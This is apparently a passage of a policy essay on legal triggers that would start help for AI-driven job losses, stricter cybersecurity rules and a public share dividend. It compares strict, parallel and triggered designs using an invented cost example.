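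Some governments have tried to count the jobs lost to AI. Since 2025, New York State has asked companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI or other automation contributed. In November 2025, the US senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies to report the jobs they cut or left unfilled because of AI. The number of unfilled jobs would be especially useful, since the recent losses seem to come mostly from reduced hiring. But companies would have to judge their own motives, and some have already blamed AI for cuts that had other causes.

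Direct help for displaced workers comes from older programmes or is still only proposed. The EU's Globalisation Adjustment Fund can pay for retraining when a company lays off at least 200 workers in four months, and since 2021 it has covered job losses from automation. It does not apply when a company only stops recruiting graduates. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI.

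### Three ways to order the work

A government could prepare for job losses in three ways. It could follow a strict sequence, waiting until AI meets a minimum standard before it starts drafting a remedy. It could work in parallel, introducing the remedy now while others work on safety. Or it could prepare a trigger, passing a law now that takes effect only when a stated event occurs.

In an invented example, a wage-insurance scheme takes three years and $0.2 billion to prepare. Once open, it costs $2 billion a year, even if AI displaces nobody. Mass job losses have a 50% chance of beginning in five years, when AI meets the standard, and would cost unprotected workers $10 billion a year. The trigger takes six months to detect the losses. The table leaves out the cost of running the scheme after the losses begin.

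| Design | Expected cost | Wait for help once losses begin | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict sequence | $15.1 billion | Three years | Starting too late |
| Parallel work | $4.2 billion | None | Paying for a scheme that nobody needs |
| Prepared trigger | $2.7 billion | Six months | Choosing a trigger that misses the harm |

With these numbers, the strict sequence is cheapest only if the chance of mass job losses is below 0.8%, and parallel work is cheapest if the chance is above 80%. In between, the trigger is cheapest, provided it works. At a 50% chance of mass job losses, parallel work would be the better choice if the trigger missed more than 12% of real cases and each miss left workers without help for three years.

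A supporter of the strict sequence could reply that the money should go to safety research first. This is a serious objection to parallel work, which costs $4.2 billion before anyone knows whether the scheme is necessary, but a weaker one to the trigger, which costs only $0.2 billion in advance. Both take up ministers' time, though, because a law that may never take effect must still pass through parliament.

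The US already has a law like this for recessions. A state's unemployed workers can get up to 13 extra weeks of benefits, without Congress having to meet first, when the share of insured workers claiming benefits reaches 5% and is at least 20% above its average for the same weeks in the previous two years. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an institute that studies AI and the law, similarly wants compulsory incident reports and clear government powers in place before the next serious accident. The June withdrawal was fast too, but developers couldn't have known in advance what would set it off.

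### A trigger for misuse

Fraud doesn't need a trigger, because ordinary models can already run cheap scams, so banks and marketplaces should be improving their defences now. A trigger is more suitable for serious hacking, since government testers can measure a model's hacking ability before most criminals have access to the model.

One possible trigger for stricter security rules is an AI model completing a simulated attack on an actively defended network in two out of ten attempts, with its safeguards off. Hospitals, utilities and public bodies would then have to install security updates within days, and the government would help small organisations pay for the work. The simulation would need active defenders because a version of Claude Mythos has already completed all of AISI's simulations without them.

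An attacker with a 20% success rate who tries ten independent targets would have an 89% chance of getting into at least one. Freely available models have tended to catch up with the leading ones within about a year, so the trigger should give some warning before anyone can download the same ability. A false alarm would mean some overtime, but the updates would be worth installing anyway.

### A trigger for job losses

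The extra unemployment benefits would be a poor model for helping graduates, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim benefits and so don't count towards the 5%. A better trigger would compare young workers' employment in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Wage insurance and a subsidy for hiring beginners would start if the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 10 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in two national surveys in a row.

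The law would have to specify which data source to use, because between 2022 and 2024 ADP's payroll records would have passed this threshold and the American Community Survey would have fallen far short of it. A national survey is more representative, but it takes longer to publish.

This trigger wouldn't show whether AI had caused the gap. That is less of a problem for wage insurance, because a worker who loses pay in a recession needs help too. The trigger also doesn't depend on how reliable AI is, so it would work even if employers had stopped hiring only because they expected better systems.

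### A trigger for unequal gains

For income, the trigger could be the share that goes to employees, measured after subtracting depreciation so that a boom in data centres doesn't distort it. If that share stayed at least two percentage points below its previous five-year average for a whole year, the government would start paying every adult a dividend from a public fund of company shares. In the US, two points would be more than $500 billion a year. Because the comparison is with a recent average, the share's slow decline over several decades wouldn't trigger the payments.

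Waiting is riskiest for this harm, because workers who have already lost their bargaining power may be unable to stop the law from being repealed before the first payment. The shares would also cost more if investors had already bid up their price. The government could reduce both risks by buying the shares now, putting them in people's own names, and using the trigger only to decide when the dividends begin.
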